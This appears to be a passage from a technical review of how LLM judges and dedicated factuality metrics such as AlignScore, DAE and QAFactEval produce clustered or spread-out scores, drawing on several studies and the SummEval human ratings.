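Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, had twelve judge models rate the overall quality of responses to 5,000 prompts, on a 1-to-5 scale and on a 1-to-10 scale. The prompts came from a public dataset that pairs each prompt with a preferred and a rejected response. The judges saw one response at a time, with no reference answer to compare it with. Each judge rated each response ten times, with random sampling switched on.

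On the 1-to-10 scale, preferred responses often scored above 8, and rejected ones scored only slightly lower. Qwen2.5 70B and Selene-1 gave even the rejected responses an average between 7 and 8. The judges were also inconsistent. Even the most consistent, Qwen2.5 70B and Selene-1 70B, gave a response their most frequent score only 70 to 80% of the time, compared with 40 to 50% for Llama 8B and Prometheus-v2.

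Clustered ratings produce ties. Girrbach and colleagues counted how often each judge scored GPT-4's preferred response higher than the other one, and how often it scored that response at least as high. The difference is the share of ties. The table shows five of the judges and the average of all twelve, with GPT-4's preference counted as the right order.

| Judge | Right, 1–5 | Tied, 1–5 | Wrong, 1–5 | Right, 1–10 | Tied, 1–10 | Wrong, 1–10 |
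|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 50% | 43% | 7% | 61% | 27% | 12% |
| Selene-1 70B | 50% | 44% | 6% | 56% | 34% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5 70B | 36% | 52% | 13% | 39% | 44% | 17% |
| Prometheus-v2 | 21% | 60% | 19% | 35% | 31% | 35% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 17% | 69% | 14% | 34% | 34% | 32% |
| Average of all twelve | 34% | 53% | 13% | 43% | 36% | 21% |

On the 1-to-5 scale, the average judge gave both responses the same score more than half the time. These ties show that the ratings often didn't reflect a difference that GPT-4 had found. Girrbach and colleagues also call the ratings inflated, but GPT-4's preferences can't show that, because even the rejected responses may have deserved a 7 or an 8.

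### Printing only the most likely number

Before a language model writes a rating, it computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. With sampling switched off, it prints the most likely number, and the other probabilities have no effect on the score. Yang Liu and colleagues addressed this in 2023, when they introduced G-Eval, a method for rating texts with GPT-4. They observed that one digit tends to dominate a judge's ratings, which leaves little variation between texts. Their remedy was to weight each possible rating n by its probability p(n):

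weighted score = Σ n × p(n)

Suppose a judge gives a probability of 0.7 to a rating of 4, 0.2 to a 3 and 0.1 to a 5. It prints a 4, but the weighted score is 2.8 + 0.6 + 0.5 = 3.9. For a second text, the judge gives 0.7 to a 4, 0.05 to a 3 and 0.25 to a 5. It prints a 4 again, but the weighted score is 4.2. The two texts get the same printed rating even though the second has a higher weighted score.

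The remedy requires access to the probabilities. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) describes how G-Eval sampled 20 ratings of each text from GPT-4 and combined them.

Weighting ratings by their probabilities can also change how strict a judge appears. If a judge assigns a probability of 0.7 to a 5 and 0.3 to a 4 on a 1-to-5 scale, it prints a 5 but has a weighted score of 4.7. Weighting can only lower a top rating and only raise a bottom one. A judge that prints the top rating for nearly every text will therefore look stricter after weighting, even though the model and prompt are the same.

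### What weighting changed

Girrbach and colleagues tested the remedy, weighted scores, on several of their judges. The next table compares printed ratings on the 1-to-10 scale with weighted scores on three tests: the share of pairs in the right order, averaged over ten benchmarks; the correlation with ratings that people or GPT-4 gave to single responses; and the rank correlation with GPT-5-mini's ordering of responses from 22 models.

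| Judge | Pairs, printed | Pairs, weighted | Single ratings, printed | Single ratings, weighted | Ordering, printed | Ordering, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selene-1 70B | 78% | 82% | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76% | 80% | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Phi-4 | 74% | 80% | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3 14B | 74% | 64% | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.40 | −0.15 |
| Prometheus-v2 | 66% | 0% | 0.36 | failed | 0.25 | failed |

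Weighting put more pairs in the right order for the first three judges. The researchers had broken ties between printed ratings at random, so the gain means the probabilities contained information about quality that the printed ratings left out. The correlation with single ratings hardly changed.

Weighting failed for the other two models. Prometheus-v2 didn't follow the instruction to output only a number. Girrbach and colleagues attribute Qwen3 14B's poor results to badly calibrated probabilities, but tokenization may be a simpler explanation. Qwen models process numbers one digit at a time, so a 10 begins with the same token as a 1. If the weighting counted that token as a 1, some of the best responses would have received the lowest scores, which would fit the negative correlation.

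Weighting didn't always widen the distribution, even where it improved the ranking. The weighted scores of Selene-1 and Llama still varied little, while those of the Qwen models varied much more. How widely scores vary therefore doesn't determine how well they rank texts. Girrbach and colleagues point out that users can stretch or shift weighted scores without changing their order. This removes the bunching, but the new average and spread are arbitrary unless the user fits them to reference scores.

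Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Single-Point Judgment* that weighting ratings by their probabilities is also limited because the probabilities are often overconfident. If a judge gives a probability of 0.98 to a rating of 4 and 0.01 each to 3 and 5, the weighted score is 4.00, the same as the rating it would have printed.

Girrbach and colleagues tried two other ways of getting a score from a model. In the first, they asked the model whether a response was good and used the probability of "yes" as the score. These scores mostly fell close to 0 or 1, whereas ratings on a 1-to-10 scale had mostly fallen between 7 and 9, so changing the scoring method can replace one cluster near the top with clusters at both ends. In the second, they trained a small classifier on the model's internal activations. For Qwen3 14B, the classifier ordered 78% of pairs correctly, compared with 64%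 for weighting, so the activations contained usable information that the model's number probabilities didn't convey.

Printing a single number explains many of the ties, but not why the scores cluster near the top. In the 12-judge experiment, ratings clustered there even with sampling on, which means a judge doesn't always print its most likely number.

### Different ratings on different runs

The same probabilities can make a judge both settle on one rating and score inconsistently. The judge that gives 0.7 to a 4 will print a 4 in about 70% of runs at a temperature of 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. Girrbach and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7, which raises each probability to the power 1/0.7 and rescales the results to sum to 1. At that setting the judge would print a 4 in about 81% of runs. Over many texts its ratings would cluster at 4, yet a repeat run would often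 change an individual score.

Haldar and Hockenmaier measured how inconsistently judges rate factuality. They used SummaC, a collection of six datasets in which people have labelled summaries as consistent or inconsistent with the source. Three judges labelled each summary three times, with the same prompt and settings. Each accuracy figure below is the average of a judge's accuracy on consistent summaries and its accuracy on inconsistent ones.

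| Judge | Krippendorff's alpha across runs | Accuracy, one run | Accuracy, majority of three | Accuracy, sampling off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.63 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.79 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

Taking the majority label helped all three judges. Haldar and Hockenmaier also conclude that switching sampling off hurts accuracy, but the evidence is weak because each drop is no larger than the standard deviation between ordinary runs (2.1 points for Llama, 0.5 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.3 for Qwen3). Switching sampling off guarantees the same label every time but doesn't make it more accurate.

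The alphas aren't comparable with the 70 to 80% in the 12-judge experiment, because alpha corrects for chance and, like kappa, can be low when one label dominates. It is also unclear how people would do on the same test, since SummaC has only one human label per summary.

### Finer and wider scales

A five-point scale forces ties, so an obvious remedy is to add points. In the 12-judge experiment, moving from five points to ten cut the average share of ties from 53% to 36%. But correct orderings rose by only about 9 percentage points while wrong ones rose by 8, which is barely better than chance. Results varied widely between judges: Llama 70B gained 11 percentage points of correct orderings and 4 of wrong ones, while InternLM2.5 gained 17 and 18. The finer scale let Llama 70B express distinctions it could already make, but it mostly replaced InternLM2.5's ties with random orderings.

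In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (January 2026), Li, Zhao and colleagues tested the effect of the scale's range instead. Twelve graduate students and six language models rated the same 150 items from 0 to 5, from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 100. All raters could use fractions, so they could make equally fine distinctions on every scale. The items came from six sources, two of which bear on factuality: SummEval, which contains news summaries, and TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. The other items concerned sentence similarity, toxic language, moral choices and chatbot answers.

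The researchers compared the students' average scores with the models' using the intraclass correlation, which equals 1 when two sets of scores are identical. Unlike a rank correlation, it falls if one set is consistently higher than the other.

| Scale | Students and models | Among the students | Among the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0.853 | 0.957 | 0.944 |
| 0 to 10 | 0.805 | 0.941 | 0.950 |
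| 0 to 100 | 0.840 | 0.953 | 0.947 |

Li and colleagues recommend the 0-to-5 scale. Its lead over the 0-to-100 scale is only 0.013, which may well be chance with 150 items. The drop on the 0-to-10 scale is larger, but it may have more to do with the people than the models. The models agreed with each other slightly better on that scale than on the others. Agreement among the six male students fell from 0.904 on the 0-to-5 scale to 0.836 on the 0-to-10 scale, while agreement among the six female students barely changed (0.933 and 0.932). The study therefore gives little reason to think that a particular range makes language models bunch their scores.

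Changing the rating scale can alter a judge's ratings by more than a simple conversion would. Li and colleagues mapped each model's three sets of scores for the SummEval summaries onto a common range. Agreement among the three sets was 0.895 for Gemini 2.5 Flash but only 0.597 for Mistral 7B.

The study also shows that similarity between texts can lower measured agreement. On the 0-to-5 scale, the students' and the models' average scores differed by about 10% of the range for both SummEval and the sentence-similarity items. Yet the intraclass correlation was 0.582 for SummEval and 0.905 for sentence similarity. This measure compares the disagreement between raters with the differences between items, so the same error lowers it more when the scores vary little.

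### Texts rated alone

Girrbach and colleagues suggest that judges give high ratings because most responses seem strong in isolation. This is plausible, since a reader who sees only one competent answer may not notice what it lacks. But their experiments didn't test this explanation, because they only compared ways of scoring single responses. A direct test would have the same judges rate the same responses alone and side by side, on the same scale.

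Isolation can't be the whole explanation for narrow score distributions in factual consistency ratings. A judge that checks a summary can compare it with the source. GPT-4 and Mistral had the source in the FactPICO study, and their distributions were still narrow.

### Prompt wording

There is better evidence that the prompt can steer a judge towards a default rating. In *PRAIB*, Żurawicki, Farganus and colleagues (2026) had five language models review 1,000 papers submitted to the machine-learning conferences ICLR and NeurIPS. The models rated the papers' merit, not their factuality, and each model reviewed every paper with both a longer and a shorter prompt.

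DeepSeek-V3's ratings of the same papers were distributed differently under two prompts. With the shorter prompt, it gave 93% of papers an 8 and none a 2. With the longer prompt, its ratings formed two clusters, with 59% of papers getting an 8, 15% a 2 and about 26% something in between. Human reviewers gave 10% of papers an 8, 1% a 2 and 87% something in between, and their most common rating was a 6.

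Qwen3.5 9B also gave higher ratings under the shorter prompt, where 88% of its ratings were an 8 or a 9, compared with 45% under the longer one. Only GPT-5 rated papers with any real consistency across the two prompts, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.76 for ICLR and 0.47 for NeurIPS. For the other models, alpha was close to zero or negative.

The prompts differed in more than the wording of the rating categories, so the experiment doesn't isolate the rubric as the cause. The figures also combine years in which the conferences used different scales, including a 1-to-6 scale at NeurIPS in 2025, so some of the clustering may reflect which numbers were available in each prompt.

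### Training that favours generous answers

Developers train chatbots to be helpful and agreeable, which could make them generous judges. Testing this would require comparing a model's ratings before and after that training, which none of these studies did. However, the studies contain evidence that training on human ratings can change the distribution of a judge's ratings.

The five reviewers in the *PRAIB* study included OpenReviewer, a small model trained on real peer reviews. Under the longer prompt, the differences between its rating frequencies and those of human reviewers added up to 10 percentage points, compared with 21 for GPT-5 and 126 for DeepSeek. OpenReviewer's distribution was also similar under every prompt. But training a model to judge doesn't always help. Selene-1 70B, which was trained for judging, gave both items in a pair the same score on the 1-to-5 scale about as often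 as the general-purpose Llama 70B.

*GUIDE* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2025) compares human and model ratings of research ideas rather than factuality. Human reviewers gave papers submitted to ICLR 2025 a mean score of 5.13, with a variance of 1.46 (a standard deviation of about 1.2). GPT-4o-mini's scores were higher and varied much less, with a mean of 6.40 and a variance of 0.10 (a standard deviation of about 0.3).

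GPT-4o-mini wrote advice about each idea, and a small classifier turned the advice, together with the paper's abstract and claimed contributions, into a score. GPT-4o-mini therefore didn't choose these numbers, even though they look like the scores of a judge stuck on one rating. Liu and colleagues' examples, such as 6.74, suggest that each score is an average of the possible ratings, weighted by the classifier's probabilities. Such averages vary less than the ratings they predict. If the classifier gives a 4 and a 7 about equal probability, the score is around 5.5 whichever rating reviewers give. The small variance may therefore come from the classifier's uncertainty.

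The high mean is better evidence of generosity, because Liu and colleagues also found that general-purpose models mostly wrote praise. They trained their own model, GUIDE-7B, to write advice that led the classifier to give scores closer to human reviewers' scores. Its mean score was 5.81, much closer to the human mean than GPT-4o-mini's, but its variance was still only 0.22.

Ordinary training rewards a model for producing one correct label. Chen and colleagues instead trained judges to match the full set of ratings that several people had given to a text, and they report closer matches and higher accuracy than with ordinary training. However, their judges learned how much people disagree about a single text, and a judge could learn that without spreading its scores more widely across texts.

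### Judges that favour the extremes

DeepSeek's cluster of 2s and 8s shows that an LLM judge can underuse the middle of a scale. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports a stronger case, from a check of the judge for a study of harmful behaviour in language models. GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the same 100 sentence completions from 0 to 10 for alignment with human values, not factuality, with 10 meaning fully aligned. GPT-4.1-mini gave a 0 or a 10 to 81% of the completions, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so for 39%.

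The researchers picked the completions so that about a third each had low, middling and high scores. They probably sorted them by earlier scores from Claude Haiku, because it was the study's main judge. If so, the selection itself would have kept Claude Haiku's scores spread out. The figure for GPT-4.1-mini is still striking, because a third of the completions had received middling scores.

GPT-4.1-mini's mean score was 3.23 and Claude Haiku's was 4.37, so GPT-4.1-mini was 1.14 points stricter on average. But the mean absolute difference between their scores on the same completion was 2.27 points. The two figures would be equal if GPT-4.1-mini had scored every completion lower, so it must have scored a fair number higher than Claude Haiku did, as we would expect from a judge that pushes middling cases towards both ends of the scale. Both judges used the same prompt and scale, so these can't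 explain why GPT-4.1-mini chose the extremes twice as often.

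## How dedicated factuality models produce a wider spread of scores

The four dedicated models in the FactPICO study, DAE, QuestEval, QAFactEval and AlignScore, each break a summary into parts, score every part and combine the results into a decimal. LLM judges usually pick a rating from a short scale instead. Much of the spread in the dedicated models' scores, and some of their apparent strictness, comes from how they divide the summary and combine the results.

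### How the four models build a score

Dependency arc entailment (DAE) scores the grammatical links between words, such as the link between a verb and its subject. Goyal and Durrett introduced it in *Evaluating Factuality in Generation with Dependency-level Entailment* (2020) and described how it labels summaries in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization* (2021). A parser finds the links in the summary. A neural network then reads the source and the summary together and estimates, for each link, the probability that the source supports it. In one example, a faulty summary says that seven games were arrested. The source supports the link between "seven" and "games" but not the one between "arrested" and "games". A source that supports a whole summary must support every link in it, so DAE labels a summary non-factual if any link is unsupported. Joseph and colleagues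 needed a number instead of a label, so they used the lowest probability that DAE gave to any link.

QuestEval generates questions and compares answers. As Scialom, Dray and colleagues (2021), in *QuestEval*, explain, it does this in both directions:

- For precision, it turns the names and nouns in the summary into questions, answers them from the source, and measures how many words the two answers share.
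- For recall, it generates questions from the source and estimates how likely it is that the summary answers each one, giving more weight to questions that seem important.

QuestEval's final score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR / (P + R), which stays close to the lower of the two. A summary with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.3 scores 0.45, so QuestEval gives low scores to summaries that are accurate but leave a lot out. When Scialom and colleagues compared it with human ratings of news summaries, precision alone correlated better with factual consistency than the full score (0.465 against 0.420). Recall adds spread that has little to do with false statements, but it may have helped in FactPICO because the students also marked summaries down for omissions.

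Fabbri, Wu and colleagues (2021) built *QAFactEval* by testing many versions of each step and keeping the best. It generates questions only from the summary, one for each noun phrase, discards any that the summary itself can't answer, and answers the rest from the source. A trained model then rates how well the source's answer matches the summary's, and the final score is the average over all questions. If the source says that the Knicks beat the Rockets and the summary says that they beat the Bucks, the question "Who did the Knicks beat?" produces two different answers and a low match rating. A question that the source seems unable to answer gets a zero.

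AlignScore (Zha et al., 2023) compares whole sentences with passages. *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (Wang, Kulkarni and Qi, 2024) describes the procedure. AlignScore cuts the source into chunks of about 350 tokens and the summary into sentences. A classifier then estimates the probability that each chunk supports each sentence. AlignScore keeps the highest probability for each sentence and averages these across the summary. *Adapting AlignScore Mertic for Factual Consistency Evaluation of Text in Russian* (Zimin, Shamsutdinova and Andriushchenko, 2025) uses the same steps for a Russian version. The FactPICO abstracts averaged 344 tokens, so many of them probably fitted into one or two chunks, which gave AlignScore few passages to compare with each sentence.

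### The same support, three different scores

Suppose a summary has five sentences, and a model estimates the source's support for them at 0.98, 0.95, 0.90, 0.40 and 0.10. The average, which AlignScore uses, is 0.67, and the minimum, which Joseph and colleagues used with DAE's links, is 0.10. An LLM judge scoring the same summary from 1 to 4 may give it a 3.

If an editor corrects the last sentence and its support rises to 0.95, the average becomes 0.84 and the minimum 0.40. The judge may well give a 3 again, because one doubtful sentence remains. Decimal scores reflect such changes but don't guarantee a wide distribution, since a model could score every summary between 0.66 and 0.68.

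The combining rule has a larger effect, which depends on the length of the text. In the next table, each part of a text has a 90% chance of scoring 0.95 and a 10% chance of scoring 0.05, independently of the other parts.

| Parts in the text | Average: mean | Average: standard deviation | Average: skewness | Minimum: mean | Minimum: standard deviation | Minimum: skewness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
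| 1 | 0.86 | 0.27 | −2.67 | 0.86 | 0.27 | −2.67 |
| 5 | 0.86 | 0.12 | −1.19 | 0.58 | 0.44 | −0.37 |
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.09 | −0.84 | 0.36 | 0.43 | +0.64 |
| 20 | 0.86 | 0.06 | −0.60 | 0.16 | 0.29 | +2.32 |

Averaging narrows the distribution as texts get longer and leaves the mean alone. The minimum first widens the distribution and then pushes it towards the bottom of the scale, and the skew changes from left to right along the way. Someone who judged strictness by skew would call the same model lenient on short texts and strict on long ones, even though it scores each part in exactly the same way. (In real texts, errors tend to cluster in the worse summaries, so averages would vary more than in this table.)

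DAE combines far more than 20 parts, because a parse has roughly one link per word. If it wrongly rejected 1% of supported links, again independently, a perfectly accurate summary with 150 links would pass 22% of the time, and one with 110 links 33%. In FactPICO, GPT-4's summaries averaged 163 tokens and Llama-2's 116. This difference in length may help explain why DAE scored Llama-2's summaries slightly higher than GPT-4's. But length can't be the main influence on DAE's scores, since by far the highest went to Alpaca's summaries, which were the longest but mostly copied.

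Further evidence that much of DAE's spread is noise comes from *PlainQAFact* (You and Guo, 2025), which tested several metrics on 400 plain-language medical summaries, half of them accurate and half with planted errors. It reported each metric's AUC, the probability that the metric scores a random accurate summary above a random inaccurate one, with ties counting as half. DAE's AUC was 0.517, and chance would give 0.5. DAE's Pearson and Kendall correlations with the correct labels were also identical, as happens when a metric answers only yes or no. If the study used DAE in that form, its figures imply that DAE gave the same verdict to nearly nine summaries in ten, probably "non-factual" given its rule about single links.

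### How evidence and wording move the scores

When a metric scores a claim against its best-supporting passage, the score also depends on how much of the source the metric is given at once. Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, scored summaries of legal judgments, science fiction stories and computer science papers. For each summary sentence, they retrieved the most similar sentences from the source, scored the summary sentence against each one, and kept the highest score. They then repeated the test, adding two neighbouring sentences on either side of each retrieved sentence. The table compares AlignScore with SummaC-ZS, which checks whether one sentence follows from another, and UniEval, which rates several qualities of a text by answering questions about it.

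| Metric | Legal, no neighbours | Legal, two each side | Stories, no neighbours | Stories, two each side | Papers, no neighbours | Papers, two each side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| SummaC-ZS | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| UniEval | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.74 |

AlignScore's average for the legal texts rose by 0.28 when it was given more context, even though the summaries were the same. Experts wrote the story summaries, so an average of 0.10 almost certainly reflects missing evidence more than false statements. A sentence that sums up a whole chapter has no single source sentence to support it. Accordingly, for the legal texts and stories, AlignScore gave its lowest scores to summary sentences that resembled many parts of the source. For the computer science papers, many metrics did the opposite, perhaps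 because several papers repeated the same claim.

Wording can change a score even when the evidence stays the same. QuestEval's precision depends on shared words, so the answers "ACL" and "Association for Computational Linguistics" get a match of 0, although they name the same organisation. Fabbri and colleagues avoided this in QAFactEval by training a model to compare meanings. On their validation data, replacing that model with word overlap lowered balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on consistent summaries and the accuracy on inconsistent ones) from 77.5% to 71.7%. But QAFactEval's scores still depend on how the questions are worded. For one summary about a footballer's unhappiness with a team selection, the match was 1.00 with one question generator and 0.30 with another.

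The penalty of scoring unanswerable questions as zero also widens QAFactEval's distribution, though it can be unfair. In one case, a summary correctly repeated an article's report that the band Twisted Sister would perform two shows, but the answering model wrongly treated the question as unanswerable, so the match scored 0.00 instead of 0.80. But removing the penalty lowered balanced accuracy from 77.5% to 72.1%, so the added spread contains useful information overall.

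Trivial edits can change AlignScore's scores sharply. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the source gives the height of some mountains as about 2,000 ft. AlignScore gave a sentence with "2,000 ft" a score of 0.98, but gave the same sentence with "2000 ft" 0.02. In a five-sentence summary, the missing comma alone would lower the average by 0.19. Yet misspelling Napoleon's wife Marie Louise as "Mari Louze" only lowered the score from 0.99 to 0.97. The researchers trained a new model on about a tenth as much data, after cleaning it and adding examples with altered names and numbers. The new model gave "2000 ft" 0.86 and the misspelt name 0.44. Its average AUC across four benchmarks was 0.831, compared with 0.796 for AlignScore, so at least some of AlignScore's variation was noise that better training could remove.

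Mujahid and colleagues tested such edits more widely by asking GPT-4o to paraphrase, simplify, shorten or otherwise reword summaries without changing their meaning. AlignScore's scores for legal texts dropped sharply after paraphrasing, shortening and the insertion of logically equivalent negations. These drops resemble the strictness towards reworded text that Ramprasad and Wallace found for short documents. However, the study had no human ratings of the edited summaries, so it can't show how far AlignScore's scores differ from people's. Some edits may also have introduced real errors despite an automatic check.

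### Adding known amounts of error

A more direct way to separate information from noise is to add errors step by step and check whether the scores change accordingly. *Peut-on faire confiance aux juges* (Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues, 2025) did this with 100 questions from Google's Natural Questions dataset and their reference answers, which mostly came from Wikipedia. Each answer had five versions, starting with a faithful paraphrase, A0. A program identified the factual details, such as dates, quantities and places, and removed those that overlapped with the question. A language model ranked the remaining details by importance, and the program divided the most important ones into four groups of similar weight. A language model, given another prompt, then changed one more group at each level from A1 to A4. In an answer about the division of Korea, the 38th parallel became the 36th at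 A1, and World War II became World War I at A4.

To check the procedure, the researchers had a human expert write the same five versions for 20 questions. Two evaluators compared the results without knowing which version was which. For the 80 pairs with errors, 82.5% of the comparisons ended in a tie or with no clear preference. The program was therefore about as good as the expert at producing graded errors, although the two evaluators agreed little beyond chance (Cohen's kappa of 0.11).

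The researchers then scored all 500 answers in three ways:

- RAGAS, a toolkit for evaluating question-answering systems, has a factual correctness metric that splits the answer and the reference into single claims. GPT-4o-mini checks the claims on each side against the other side, and the metric combines precision and recall.
- The researchers' own variant has an open-weight language model split the answer into claims. An entailment model, a small classifier trained to tell whether one text follows from another, checks them. Gatti Pinheiro, in *Can We Trust the Judges*, explains that the score is the share of claims that the reference supports.
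- Six language models acted as direct judges. They compared each answer with the reference, wrote feedback and gave a rating from 1 to 5.

Scores should fall as errors increase, so a correlation close to −1 is best. The last column of the table is the squared Pearson correlation, the share of the variance in the scores that a straight-line decline across the five levels accounts for.

| Method | Language model | Pearson | Kendall | Variance that follows the error level |
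|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGAS | GPT-4o-mini | −0.87 | −0.95 | 76% |
| Claims and entailment | Llama 3.3 70B | −0.83 | −0.94 | 69% |
| Claims and entailment | Gemma 3 12B | −0.82 | −0.96 | 67% |
| Direct judge | Llama 3.3 70B | −0.74 | −0.86 | 55% |
| Direct judge | Phi-4 14B | −0.74 | −0.81 | 55% |
| Direct judge | Mistral Small 3.1 24B | −0.71 | −0.76 | 50% |
| Direct judge | Gemma 3 4B | −0.63 | −0.79 | 40% |
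| Direct judge | Qwen2.5 7B | −0.63 | −0.72 | 40% |
| Direct judge | Prometheus-v2 7B | −0.62 | −0.70 | 38% |

RAGAS's average score fell steadily from 1 to about 0.2 as answers contained more errors, while Prometheus-v2's hardly changed. Most of the spread in RAGAS's scores therefore reflected how many errors an answer contained. Prometheus-v2's scores still had a correlation of −0.62 with the number of errors, which is possible because they varied little for other reasons too.

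Llama 3.3 70B's two results make the most useful comparison because the same model appears in both. Its correlation was −0.74 as a direct judge and −0.83 when it only split the answer into claims, which the entailment model then checked. The 95% confidence intervals don't overlap.

The test favours methods that count claims. According to Gatti Pinheiro, the pipeline changed the facts in roughly equal steps, reaching 80% by A4, so the share of correct claims should fall almost linearly. The judges' rubric didn't follow those steps. It gave a 5 only for a fully accurate answer, a 3 for "some inaccuracies" and a 2 for "multiple" ones. But the rubric can't explain the whole gap, since a judge that gave the five versions a 5, 3, 2, 2 and 1 would still have a correlation of −0.94.

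Counting claims also ignores how much each one matters to the reader. One question asked who breaks a tie in the US Senate. Even the A4 answer correctly named the vice president, though it got the legal source, a date and the number of past votes wrong. A judge that gave this answer a middling rating would look insensitive to errors in the table, but a person might have done the same. Nobody rated the 500 answers for accuracy, so the study shows which methods track the number of errors, but not which are stricter than people.

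RAGAS and the entailment variant are also different systems from the four in FactPICO. Their results suggest that scoring a text in parts can produce an informative spread, but they don't show that the spread in DAE's or AlignScore's scores is informative.

### Explanations that the source does not contain

Joseph and colleagues suspected that dedicated models wrongly flagged accurate explanations as errors. You and Guo measured how often such explanations occur. They collected 200 plain-language summaries that researchers had written of their own medical reviews, and annotators compared the 2,740 sentences with the reviews' abstracts. The annotators classed 44% of the sentences as explanations that added information, such as a definition or background. For 66% of those, the abstract contained nothing to check them against. A metric that accepts only what the source supports would therefore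 reject over a quarter of all these expert-written sentences.

You and Guo's metric, PlainQAFact, gives these sentences more evidence. A classifier first labels each sentence as a simplification of the abstract or as an added explanation. The metric then generates questions and compares answers, much like QAFactEval. It answers questions about simplifications from the abstract alone. For explanations, it also searches medical textbooks and StatPearls, a clinical reference work. The final score is

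score = (s × nₛ + e × nₑ) / (nₛ + nₑ)

where s and e are the average scores of the simplifications and the explanations, and nₛ and nₑ are their numbers. This is simply the average over all sentences, so PlainQAFact differs from a metric like AlignScore in its evidence and its way of scoring a sentence, but not in how it combines sentences.

The extra evidence helped on summaries made up only of explanations, where the AUC rose from 0.727 with the abstract alone to 0.810 with all three sources. On complete summaries, PlainQAFact scored 0.964, the same as QAFactEval, which uses no outside sources. Retrieving evidence for every sentence, instead of just the explanations, lowered the AUC to 0.932, partly because irrelevant passages can lead to wrong answers.

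PlainQAFact did much worse on FareBio, a set of summaries written by language models, with an AUC of 0.661 against 0.864 for QuestEval. You and Guo blame the dataset, which has incomplete labels and only 33 inaccurate summaries. They may be right, but language models also wrote FactPICO's summaries, so the FareBio result is a reason for caution about using PlainQAFact on FactPICO.

These results also can't show whether PlainQAFact removes the apparent strictness, because AUC depends only on the order of the scores. A metric that gave every accurate explanation 0.3 and every false one 0.2 would have a perfect AUC and still look very strict.

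*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) has more direct evidence about the level of scores. It compares human summaries with those of five language models by averaging four metrics that split a text into claims and check each one. By default, the metrics could use both the source document and web searches. When the researchers restricted them to the source, the human summaries of science news scored below those of all five models, which reversed the default result. This is probably because the human writers had added background from outside the article, which the restricted metrics counted as unsupported even when it was true.

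The restriction left the main findings unchanged on four other datasets, where departures from the source were less often background information. Outside evidence can thus remove the apparent strictness towards correct explanations, but it does so by changing the standard from factual consistency to accuracy about the world. A summary that is accurate about the world can still present a fact as the article's content when the article never mentioned it.

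## News summaries that human raters mostly call accurate

Researchers often test automatic evaluators on SummEval, a collection of news summaries that human experts rated for factual consistency. The experts gave most of the summaries full marks. Several LLM judges gave full marks much less often, so either the judges are too strict or the experts overlooked errors.

### How people rated SummEval

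Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020), in *SummEval*, picked 100 articles at random from a test set of CNN and Daily Mail stories and collected summaries of each from 16 systems, 1,600 in total. (Fabbri later led the work on QAFactEval.) Some of the systems were extractive, meaning that they copy sentences from the article, and the others wrote their own. Raters scored each summary from 1 to 5 on four dimensions:

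- coherence: whether the sentences build on each other
- consistency: whether the article supports every statement
- fluency: whether the individual sentences are well written
- relevance: whether the summary contains the important content and little else

Five crowd workers and three experts rated every summary. The crowd workers came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and each had at least 10,000 approved tasks. The experts had all written about automatic summarization.

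In the first round, the experts agreed with each other slightly less than the crowd workers did (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.41 against 0.49). The researchers then held a second round for the experts only. If two experts' scores were within a point of each other and the third expert's was more than two points away from either one, the third expert had to check that score again and could see the others' scores. Alpha rose to 0.71, partly because this procedure targeted disagreement, but it also put pressure on lone dissenters. If one expert gave a 2 because of an error that both colleagues had missed, only that expert had to reconsider.

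### Experts and crowd workers

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that 89% of the human consistency ratings were 5s, 7% were 2s, 2% were 3s, 2% were 1s, and almost none were 4s. These must be the experts' ratings, because their mean of 4.67 matches the average of the expert scores that Fabbri and colleagues report for each system. *TRUE* (2022), a benchmark that combines 11 factual consistency datasets, counts a SummEval summary as consistent only if all three experts gave it a 5, and 81.6% of the summaries met that standard.

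The experts still disagreed about some summaries after the second round. Of their ratings, 11% were below 5, and 18.4% of the summaries received at least one such rating. On average, 1.8 of the three experts marked down each of these summaries, so about 40% of the ratings for them were still 5s.

Most of the high scores were probably deserved. LEAD-3, which copies an article's first three sentences, averaged 4.98 for consistency, and the other extractive systems scored between 4.97 and 4.99. Two systems that wrote their own sentences, Improve-abs and GPT-2, averaged only 3.27 and 3.40 and account for about 60% of all the points the experts deducted. Because so many summaries consist of copied text, the strong left skew of the experts' ratings (a skewness of −2.7) is not evidence of leniency. The experts also marked down the reference summaries, which people had written for the news sites.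 These averaged 4.47, lower than most of the systems, because they often contained links or teasers for other articles.

Fabbri and colleagues don't report what share of the crowd workers' ratings were 5s. But they print five examples with average consistency scores from both groups:

| Summary | Experts | Crowd workers |
|---|---|---|
| Palace guard slips, well written and accurate | 5.0 | 3.8 |
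| Palace guard slips, with a factual error | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| Palace guard slips, accurate but repetitive | 5.0 | 3.2 |
| Reference summary about a footballer, with a teaser | 2.0 | 3.6 |
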